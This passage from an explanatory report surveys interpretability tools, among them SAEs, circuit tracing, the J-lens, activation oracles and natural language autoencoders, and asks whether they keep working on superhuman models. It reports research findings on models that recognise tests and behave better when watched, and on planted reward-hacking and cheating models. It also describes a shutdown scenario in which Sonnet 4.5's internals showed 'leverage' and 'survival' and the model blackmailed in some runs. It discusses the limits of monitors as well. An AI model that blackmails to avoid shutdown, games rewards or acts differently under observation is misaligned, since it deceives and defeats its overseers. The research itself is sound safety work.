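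None of these three projects reported a laboratory experiment that started from an unlabelled latent and confirmed a new biological mechanism. Such an experiment would be the biological counterpart of the grandmaster study. It would be stronger evidence in one respect, because it would test the concept against biology itself, whereas the grandmasters' answers counted as correct when they agreed with AlphaZero.

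### What carries over to general models

These systems were less likely than a language model to learn human concepts, because AlphaZero never saw a human game and ESM-2 learned from evolved protein sequences. If researchers can find human concepts in them, they should expect to find many in a model trained on human writing. Finding human concepts in these systems also supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, but chess is a narrow domain. Its rules define what a check is and make a fork useful, so any strong player will probably learn both. No comparable rules determine which concepts a model needs to write a persuasive letter or plan a research project.

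Labels are harder to check in a general model than in a chess model. A short program can test millions of chess positions overnight for whether a queen threatens mate in one. Because no such program can decide whether a passage shows an intention to deceive, researchers would usually have to rely on people or other models to judge labels like that one. These judgements become less reliable on tasks where the model outperforms people.

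Schut's method needs a way to tell good lines of play from bad ones. AlphaZero's search provides this, and automatic tests could provide it for a language model that writes programs or proofs. Reinforcement learning also seems most likely to produce new concepts there, so the method might be useful for general models on the tasks where SAEs have the least information to draw on. The method would be harder to apply to business strategy, where it may take years to find out which plan was better.

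Published examples also make the average latent look easier to understand than it is. Lin and colleagues describe their table of labelled latents as non-exhaustive, and the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed two filters. Researchers reasonably present the cases they understand, since a list of unexplained latents is of little use to readers. Estimating how much of a superhuman system people can understand would require a random sample of its latents and a count of those they couldn't explain.

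Even then, chess would have an unusual advantage, because it has centuries of written theory and Schut's team could ask world champions to study a few dozen puzzles. Many fields in which a general model might develop new concepts have far fewer experts, and some have none yet.

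## How are the strongest language models examined now?

Language models lack these advantages of chess, but their developers have stronger reasons to study their internals. In 2026, Anthropic used SAEs and other interpretability methods to assess its models before release and published findings in their system cards. These models are better than experts at some tasks and worse at others. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judges the model far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers.

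### SAEs in system cards

Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its most capable model when it published the system card in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, the company trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

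Anthropic used gradient attribution to find the latents that mattered for a particular action. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a latent rose slightly, and multiplying it by the latent's value estimates the latent's contribution. For example, a latent with a value of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 contributes about 0.1, while one with a value of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 contributes about 2, so the less active latent matters far more. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so researchers also need to change the latent and observe the effect, as they did when they suppressed Mythos Preview's latents for security risks.

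Anthropic also used the SAE to monitor the model during training. *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated pipeline that identified latents for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating). Anthropic chose these latents by comparing pairs of texts in which only one text contained the concept. The pipeline then regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged suspicious ones.

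Used this way, an SAE works much like a probe. Researchers decide what to worry about, supply examples, and choose from directions the SAE has already learned. The SAE can reveal something unexpected only when they go through all the latents that contributed to an action.

The methods did find things that the model's written reasoning left out. *Section 4a* reports that representations of rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active while Mythos Preview did something it wasn't allowed to do, even when its reasoning gave no sign of this. In about 29% of the main behavioural tests, its internal activity suggested that it recognised the test without writing this down. Anthropic reported that the internals of a later model, Mythos 5, similarly indicated that it recognised certain reckless or destructive actions as wrong while taking them.

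A figure like 29% depends on the labels being right. A latent labelled "this is a test" might respond to any text that seems artificial, including a badly written email from a real customer. Anthropic suppressed the representation to find out whether it affects behaviour. In Claude Opus 4.6, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, according to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. In Opus 4.7, deception increased more than it had in earlier models, according to All Things How. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but the effects on behaviour were modest.

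These results matter to anyone who relies on behavioural tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. They are also good evidence that SAEs and similar methods still find human concepts in very capable models. But Anthropic searched for human concepts, so the results can't show what share of the model's features people would understand.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published comparable work on older or smaller models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give bad advice on narrow subjects, and it then misbehaved much more widely. The researchers compared the model's latents before and after this training and found that one, for a toxic persona, largely controlled the change. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 lets outside researchers try similar methods on the Gemma 3 models.

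### Tracing circuits

Circuit tracing is meant to show how one active latent leads to another, which a list of active latents doesn't. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" He writes that the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together activate one for Austin.

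To draw such a diagram, researchers can use transcoders, the relatives of SAEs that Lin and colleagues applied to chess. They run the model on one prompt and record the active latents in each layer. They also hold fixed how the model moved information between tokens on that prompt. In the simplest case, the effect of one latent on a later one is then a multiplication:

contribution = value of the earlier latent × (its direction · the later latent's template)

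Suppose the Dallas latent has a value of 3 and its direction matches the Texas template by 0.5. It then contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A "state" latent with a value of 2 and a match of 0.4 contributes 0.8. If the part of the activation that the transcoders failed to reconstruct contributes 0.2, the total is 2.5, and Dallas accounts for 60% of it. Researchers repeat this for every pair of active latents, drop the small contributions and draw the rest as arrows. They can check the diagram by replacing Texas with California, which should change the answer to Sacramento.

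The diagram explains one answer to one prompt. It leaves out whatever the transcoders fail to capture, and because the method holds fixed the movement of information between tokens, it doesn't explain why the model moved information from "Dallas" to later tokens. Amodei wrote that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

A latent without a label would leave part of the diagram unexplained, but the arrows would still show what activates it and what it activates, which could help someone work out a label. If a latent in the medical model had arrows from five blood values and one to "complication", a doctor would at least know which patients to study.

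### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method starts from the model's vocabulary and identifies which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. It doesn't require researchers to choose concepts or supply labels.

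The researchers measure how a slight change in each entry of an activation would change the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian. They average it over positions in a thousand prompts:

J = average of (change in the final activation ÷ change in the activation *x*)

The model already has a table *W* that turns its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, the readout for *x* is therefore:

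scores = W(Jx)

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones this activation tends to make the model output. Gurnee's team calls the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

Averaging over prompts nearly removes effects that are specific to one prompt. Suppose one of 1,000 prompts asks the model to answer "yes" if a text is about spiders. A direction for spiders might make "yes" 1 point more likely in that prompt but have no effect on "yes" in the other 999, so its average effect on "yes" is 0.001 points. If the same direction makes "spider" 0.2 points more likely in every prompt, its average effect on "spider" is 0.2 points, and "spider" ranks first.

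The method gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, each with a positive strength. It resembles an SAE whose decoder directions are each labeled with a token. But these directions were not trained to reconstruct the activation, and most of the activation lies outside the J-space.

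To test whether the model uses what the J-lens finds, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts that required a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

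One direction can also affect the answers to many kinds of question. Swapping the directions for France and China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original word was weak in the readout, so the model may have stored those concepts in another form.

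The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace, an idea from neuroscience that many specialised brain processes work separately while a small shared store makes selected information available to all of them. The comparison concerns how the model uses information, and the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an openly available model.

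### What lies outside the J-space

The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain. Even the model's representation of a single concept was mostly outside the J-space. To measure this, the researchers averaged the activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracted the average for other concepts. About 6–7% of the result was in the J-space.

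That small part had most of the influence on the answer when the model had to name something. In one test, the model picked an item from a category, such as a sport, and the researchers tried to replace it with another. When they swapped only the J-space parts, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else.

However, much of what the model does doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced Spanish with French in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

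In another test, the model continued a text with line breaks at a regular width. This requires tracking the length of each line, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer. The model had the information in both cases, but it entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or reason with it.

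The team also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice tests and on judging whether a review was positive. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

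The researchers found that few SAE latents had directions close to the J-space. The others were mostly about grammar and bookkeeping. This is somewhat reassuring, since a model may need a huge number of such latents without any of them being alien. But the same part of the model could also contain pattern recognition that people can't follow. A grandmaster often sees the right move before working out why, and a model may do something similar with proteins.

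In one of the team's examples, Sonnet 4.5 was given a protein's raw sequence, and its J-lens readout included the protein's biological function. Biologists can understand that conclusion and could check it, but the readout doesn't show which patterns in the sequence led to it. If models surpass people mainly by recognising patterns, their conclusions may stay readable long after the steps behind them become unreadable.

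Conclusions could become unreadable too. The J-lens has a direction only for concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" (smuggling instructions into text that a model reads) shows up as two separate words. The team has a version for longer phrases, but it still uses existing words. A concept that people have no words for might appear as several loosely related tokens or not at all.

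The researchers couldn't make sense of the top tokens at some positions. They don't know whether these were noise, concepts without a one-token name or real content they failed to recognise, and they hadn't measured how often this happened. Those unexplained readouts are the place to look for concepts that people lack. Counting such readouts in models of different strength would test the old expectation better than any of the examples that worked.

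### Auditing with the J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues also used the method to look for dangerous reasoning. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's emails, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, its readout included "leverage" and "scandal", then "threat", "survival" and "shutdown". It also included "fake" and "fictional".

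The researchers removed the directions for words that showed the model had recognised the situation as artificial. The model then wrote that this was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour. The ordinary test would not have revealed the blackmail.

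Models in which researchers planted problems are a fairer test of the method, because the right answer is known. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were common in the readout at the start of its answers to 40 ordinary programming requests, while a comparison model showed essentially none. Another model had learned to exploit biases in the systems that score models in training, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even for unrelated questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. An older method, which applies *W* directly to the activation without *J*, found neither word.

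However, the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know the second model's secret would have needed to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list of 25 tokens that were mostly about being an AI assistant. The team also warns that misbehaviour might bypass the J-space if the model has practised it enough, as the handling of line breaks does. The models in these experiments, up to Opus 4.6, are weaker than those Anthropic has released since.

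Training can change what the J-lens finds. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful ethical answers when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. It was then more honest in later tests without interruptions. Its dishonesty score on reports about faked software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, and words such as "ethical" and "truth" became more common in the readout. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on them. Training could also make a model's internals less readable, intentionally or not.

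### What each method needs from people

All of these methods depend on human concepts, but at different points.

| Method | What people have to supply | If the model uses a concept that people lack |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A concept and examples of it, beforehand | Nobody knows to look for it |
| SAE | A label, afterwards | A latent may isolate it but has no label |
| Circuit tracing | Labels for the latents along the way | The diagram has a gap, with known causes and effects around it |
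| J-lens | Words in the model's vocabulary | The readout is confusing or empty |

The J-lens is the easiest to use today because its readouts are words. For the same reason, it may lose the most usefulness if models start to think in concepts that have no words. An SAE could still isolate such a concept, and a circuit could show what it does. Methods that translate activations into whole sentences can express more than single words can, but their output is more likely to contain made-up claims.

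Researchers could usefully combine the methods by looking for SAE latents that strongly affect a model's answers but have neither a good label nor a clear J-lens readout. Most would probably be bookkeeping or mixtures of ordinary features. The rest might represent concepts that people haven't learned yet.

### Will interpretability keep up?

In 2025, Amodei worried that interpretability might not be ready in time. He thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He would also "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. He therefore described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. Interpretability might be ready too late even if it doesn't stop working at human level.

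Amodei also set Anthropic the nearer goal of having interpretability reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. The system cards of 2026 show that it detects some. Checking whether it detects most requires knowing how many problems there are, which is possible only when somebody has planted them. In the exercise Amodei describes, one team planted a problem in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability. But people can plant only problems they can think of, so success in such exercises may not carry over to problems that depend on unfamiliar concepts.

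His measure of progress was also somewhat generous. He wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model may contain a billion, which would put the share found at about 3%. But most of the latents counted in the 30 million were dead, and excluding them lowers the share to about 1%.

Neel Nanda doesn't expect researchers to understand models fully in time. He would rather combine partial tools that each catch some problems the others miss. His unenthusiastic response to Cammarata's essay in October 2026 suggests he hasn't changed his mind.

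How well this works depends on whether the tools fail on the same cases. Suppose three tools each miss 30% of problems. If their failures are independent, all three miss a problem only 2.7% of the time:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

Now suppose that a tenth of all problems involve concepts people lack, and every tool misses those. Each tool then misses about 22% of the rest, which again makes 30% overall, but the three together miss:

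0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22³ ≈ 0.11

That is four times as many. A fourth or fifth tool of the same kind would barely help, because nearly all the remaining misses come from the shared blind spot. Tools that don't rely on human concepts, such as behavioural tests that check only the outcome, would help more.

Leo Gao, who led the study of GPT-4's SAE, still favours the ambitious aim of understanding networks completely. If a model is deceiving someone, a detector may reveal it, but a person who understands the mechanism can also tell why it is happening and whether a repair has removed the cause or only the symptom. Partial tools can also stop working when developers change how they build models, and often no one notices.

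The ambitious programme has to cover unfamiliar concepts, because a complete explanation includes them. This makes it harder than Nanda's approach, and five years may not be enough. It would also give the clearest answer about whether these techniques keep working beyond human level, since researchers who tried to explain everything would find out which parts of a model they couldn't explain. Nanda's approach could protect people well for years without anyone learning whether such parts exist.

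## Can AI systems explain what people cannot?

In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Hubinger doubted that the fall at the end of Olah's curve was inevitable. He called it "just an artifact of using a human overseer" and thought that interpretability might keep rising, or at least level off, if AI systems helped the overseer.

AI systems can help when an explanation is too long for people to read. According to the same post, Olah imagined turning a network into code that people could understand, and thought the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. Nobody reads that much code, but AI systems could read it and answer questions about it. For Hubinger's reply to hold beyond human level, an AI system would have to do something harder: take a concept that no person has and explain it in a form that a person can use.

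### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

Suppose researchers run a model on a million tokens, and a latent fires on 1,000 of them. It has a value of 10 on 100 tokens, all from passages about earthquakes, and a value of 2 on the other 900, which come from passages about trembling hands and rattling windows. An automated labeller given only the strongest cases labels the latent "earthquakes". The latent does not fire on another 400 tokens about earthquakes, perhaps because they are about insurance.

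A lenient test would mix the 100 strongest firings with 100 random tokens and ask which ones activate the latent. Random tokens are almost never about earthquakes, so the label would get practically all 200 right. But suppose researchers use it to predict the latent's value everywhere, with 10 for every token about earthquakes and 0 for the rest:

| Tokens | Number | Actual value | Predicted value | Total squared error |
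|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes, latent fires | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Earthquakes, latent silent | 400 | 0 | 10 | 40,000 |
| Other shaking | 900 | 2 | 0 | 3,600 |
| Everything else | 998,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total error is 43,600, about three times the 13,600 from ignoring the latent and predicting 0 everywhere. Lowering the prediction for earthquakes to 2, the best single value, reduces the error to 11,600. Even then, the label explains only 15% of the latent's variation, despite its nearly perfect test score.

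In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how well people understand weaker activations, using SAEs for a very small language model. Readers saw five passages, four that activated a latent about equally strongly and one that didn't activate it, and had to pick the one that didn't. Guessing would score 20%. People scored 78% when the activating passages came from the strongest tenth of activations, but 65% on average across all strengths. In earlier work, they had tried replacing a model's real latent values with values predicted from labels while the model was running, with mostly negative results.

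The odd-one-out test needs no label, so a latent can pass even if people recognise its concept but can't put it into words. The test can also be used to compare people and AI systems directly. Mostly the same latents were easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as for people, but people usually scored higher. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored only 27%. If AI systems did much better than people on some latents, those latents might follow patterns that people can't see. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of this.

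### Agents that test their explanations

An AI agent can test a label before anybody relies on it. For the neuron labeled "stop", it could write "the bus will stop here" and "don't stop now", run both sentences through the model, and find that only the second activates the neuron. It could then narrow the label and try again.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that works this way but explains a model's behaviour rather than its latents. CHIVE collects 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a language model searches them for unexpected behaviour. An agent then suggests possible causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

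In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function that picks a random number. With the inputs in the example, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, typically 2 to 9. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 answers, so the names had apparently misled it.

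An investigation like this costs about one or two dollars. People don't have to trust the agent's judgement, because they can repeat the experiment and count the errors themselves. A weaker agent will think of fewer good experiments, but the results of those experiments are just as valid. The main limits are that an agent can test only the explanations it thinks of, and that these experiments don't show what happens inside the model.

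The team also tested whether seeing a model's internal activations helps predict its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then predicted whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. In one version, it could also use an SAE to see the 15 most active latents, with labels, at tokens of its choice. This did not make its predictions more accurate. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, two newer tools that turn activations into text, didn't help either. All three tools sometimes gave Opus useful information, but at other times their output missed the point or was misleading.

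This counts against Hubinger's reply, since the AI reader did just as well without seeing the model's internals. But the models it was reading, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B, are much weaker than the reader, Opus 4.8, which may have been able to predict most of their behavior from the text alone. The internals might be more useful when the model under study is stronger than the reader.

### Models that answer questions about activations

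Researchers can also train a language model to take activations directly as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, an approach called LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider range of tasks.

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. When the oracle processes a placeholder, the recorded activation is scaled to the length of the oracle's own activation and added to it:

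new activation = own activation + (length of own activation) × (recorded activation ÷ its length)

The oracle then answers the question as it would any other. It learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a review is positive, what tone the model was told to use, or which words come just before or after the recorded activations.

One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle had never seen activations from models trained this way, so it had learned something more general than its training tasks.

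Oracles also make things up. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to catch many of these errors on a secret-word task: have the oracle answer ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. Accuracy rose from 46.6% overall to 94.3% among the answers kept, but only 19.4% of the items passed the filter, so roughly three in five correct answers were lost. The filter removes guesses that vary between attempts, but it wouldn't remove an error that the oracle makes every time, such as describing an unfamiliar concept as the nearest familiar one.

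Bauer and colleagues also warn that an oracle can appear to read a model's thoughts when it has only inferred what text the model was processing and answered the question from that text.

### Translating activations into text and back

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which nobody can write for a concept that people lack. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need such questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs on several Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the motivation was that earlier tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves".

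An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation *x* into a few short paragraphs of text. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. The loss is the squared error, as for an SAE, but the activation has to pass through English instead of a list of latents:

loss = ‖x − reconstructor(verbaliser(x))‖²

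Both models first train on summaries written by Claude, so the descriptions start out as readable English. The verbaliser then writes descriptions of many activations, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce the kinds that lead to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor trains at the same time. Explained variance is typically 0.3–0.4 after the first stage, and it reached 0.6–0.8 in the finished NLAs.

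The descriptions helped Anthropic explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and before any plausible cue in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

In another test, AI agents had to find out why a model misbehaved. Researchers had trained it to exploit known biases in the systems that score models. Agents with an NLA identified this cause even without access to the training data. An SAE did not reliably help, because it had latents for individual biases but none for the idea of exploiting them. The NLA's success depended on which layer it was applied to. Its descriptions of a later layer mentioned some of the biases but not the idea of exploiting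 them.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that these descriptions can reveal knowledge that a model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language or the period in which a book was written. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. This is the closest result so far to what Hubinger hoped for. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so a stronger model could work out what Qwen couldn't report.

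### Useful descriptions with false details

NLA descriptions are often wrong about details. One passage gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said that the passage was revealing someone's real name, but it suggested the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

This example, from an NLA for Qwen, appears in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The team checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for openly available models and found that the source text contradicted or didn't support 76–93% of the claims in their descriptions. Even so, a separate language model that saw only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. When the team retrained NLAs on three models, false claims became more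 common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had instead found that the rate stayed roughly constant, and that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations.

The training method helps explain how a description can be useful but false. For a passage about a Korean royal court, a description that names the wrong king still leads the reconstructor to roughly the right activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is correct.

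*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor to rank descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the NLA's description of an activation above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the competing description was a copy with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. That is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance, because there were only 35 comparisons and the standard error was 6.7 points. A person would probably do no better, because the reconstructor could compare each description with the real activation.

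The most important claims are about what the model is doing, such as planning to deceive somebody, and can't be checked against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked such claims indirectly. During tests, descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested more often than they did during ordinary conversations. They tended to mention it less when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

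The researchers also tested the effect of editing a description. Before Opus wrote the second line of a rhyme, the NLA's description suggested that Opus planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. This made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The descriptions therefore reflect something that affects the model's output, even though many of their details are invented.

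More training does not necessarily help. Bazzani and Mossing found that after a while, descriptions became less informative about a book's period and the method behind a maths answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. They made the descriptions more accurate with a short final training stage in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. But the language model could score only claims that it could check against the text. An NLA might therefore learn to be accurate where somebody can check it and remain unreliable about the reasoning of the model it describes.

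### New words for a model's concepts

A correct explanation may still be too long for a person to use, such as a rule that adds up five thousand weighted measurements. The person needs either a shorter description or a concept that makes the long one manageable.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people need new words, shared with models, to understand AI. A good new word names a concept at a useful level of detail, so people can reuse it without repeating the full description. In their method, researchers add a word to a model's vocabulary and use examples of the concept to train only the list of numbers that represents the word. One new word gave them better control over the length of a model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

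These experiments taught human concepts to a model. Understanding a model beyond human level would require teaching the model's concepts to people, which is harder because nobody can insert a list of numbers into a person's brain. People would have to learn these concepts from examples, much as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves. If doctors learned to recognise the blood-test pattern from the medical example, they could name it, and a latent for it would then have a one-word label.

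A model might also explain its own new words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain such words, then replaced the word in a prompt with the explanation and checked whether it had the same effect. Some explanations contained what the team calls machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that seemed unrelated to the concept but changed the model's answers in a similar way. An explanation can therefore pass this test without helping a person understand the concept.

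### Trusting the explainer

An explainer may miss concepts if it has less knowledge than the model it studies, but extra knowledge can make its explanations misleading. Suppose a model is processing text about a country whose currency it hasn't learned. An explainer that identifies the country can supply the currency from its own knowledge, and the answer will look as if it came from the model's activations.

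*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) reports evidence of this problem. A Llama model trained to read activations averaged 64% on questions of this kind, but the original Llama model did equally well when given only the text. In an experiment where the explainer had knowledge that the target model lacked, the explainer tended to make up answers from its own knowledge.

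Using an explainer from another company is also difficult. A Llama model that read another Llama model's activations answered 79% of the currency questions correctly. A model from the Ministral family, trained to read the same kind of activations, got none right.

This is one reason to start the explainer as a copy of the target, as oracles and NLAs do. A copy has the same concepts as the original and will probably keep up with it as models improve. But if people suspect the original of deceiving them, they have to rely on a copy of the model they suspect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that training the copy to reconstruct activations may make it report honestly even when the original would not. That is plausible for broad themes, but Denamganaï's result suggests that the training does little to make the copy get individual claims right.

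A model may also use information that it can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente's team gives the example of a backdoor, a planted trigger that makes a model misbehave. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even if other methods can detect it in the activations. An SAE might then find a latent for something that no NLA description mentions.

The best protection is to have explainers make predictions that people can check. If an AI system claims that a latent in the medical model detects early kidney damage, doctors can test the claim by examining the patients whose data activate it, even if they can't follow the system's reasoning. CHIVE's results are trustworthy for the same reason. But this works only where people can judge the outcome, and they can't in the case of the diamond and the camera.

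### Explanations for computers

ARC, which devised the diamond example, has looked for a way round this problem that doesn't require anyone to understand the model. It wants formal explanations of a network's behaviour that a computer can find and use. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the basic idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), which is to assume that quantities are unrelated until an argument shows that they are connected, and to revise the estimate with each such argument.

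Suppose a network makes a certain error whenever two of its neurons are active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If they are unrelated, the error should occur on this share of inputs:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

Now suppose an analysis of the weights shows that the first neuron often activates the second, so that the second is active in half of the cases where the first is. The new estimate is:

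0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200

The explanation is useful because it makes the estimate more accurate. Nobody had to find out what either neuron represents, so the explanation would work just as well if both neurons represented concepts that people lack.

For the vault, a computer would first look for an explanation of why the AI predicts that the camera will show the diamond in cases that people trust. It would then check whether the same explanation applies in a new case. If a thief has tampered with the camera, the AI may still predict a picture of the diamond, but for a different reason, and the computer could raise an alarm. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The owners would know not to trust the picture, even though they wouldn't know from the alarm what had happened.

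Nobody has made this work for a large model. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating how often small language models produce very unlikely outputs. The methods closer to ARC's approach, which extrapolated from the models' activations, did worse than methods that searched for inputs likely to cause the output. In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each that perform simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC offered the collection as a challenge because it could not yet fully explain some of the networks. Gemma 2 9B, a small language model, has about six million times as many weights as the largest of them.

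## Which experiments would test the expectation?

How much people will need AI explainers or formal explanations depends partly on whether the old expectation about human level is right. Olah's curve has no units, so almost any result fits it. A version that could fail has to state what will fall, where the fall will begin and what will cause it. For example:

*When researchers train SAEs in the same way on models of increasing strength, the share of latents that experts can explain holds steady or rises up to human level. Beyond it, the share falls because the models use concepts that experts lack.*

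The expectation would be wrong if the share didn't fall, if it fell steadily from the weakest models on, or if it fell because the SAEs had stopped isolating features. Researchers could look for the fall in game networks of different strengths, or in different subjects within one language model. They could also vary the strength of the reader, or plant something in a model and see who finds it.

### Scoring an explanation

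All of these tests need a pass mark. Suppose one expert studies inputs that activate a latent and writes a description. A second expert sees only the description and predicts whether each of 20 new inputs will activate the latent. A coin toss decides whether each new input is an activating or a non-activating one, and the non-activating ones include near misses. If the pass mark is 16 correct predictions, someone guessing at random has about a 0.6% chance of passing.

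The inputs have to be new because a description can fit the examples it was based on and still be wrong. For instance, the description "stop" fit the examples for a neuron that fired on "don't stop".

Researchers should draw the latents at random, because published examples are mostly ones that somebody understood. Colin and colleagues picked the latents that contributed most to a classification, which suited their question but left out most of the dictionary. A second random sample, weighted toward latents that fire often, would keep thousands of rare, easy latents from hiding a few important ones.

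The tests also need a random baseline, because the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues built scored almost as well on labels as normal ones. Suppose experts can explain 80% of latents in a network at human level and 70% in a stronger one. If they can explain 50% of the latents in partly random SAEs for both networks, the advantage of normal training has shrunk from 30 points to 20. But if the baseline also fell, from 50% to 40%, the advantage is still 30 points, and the drop from 80% to 70% may only reflect that the stronger network's activations are harder to describe.

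### How many latents a test needs

To tell a share *p*₁ from a share *p*₂, each group needs about this many latents:

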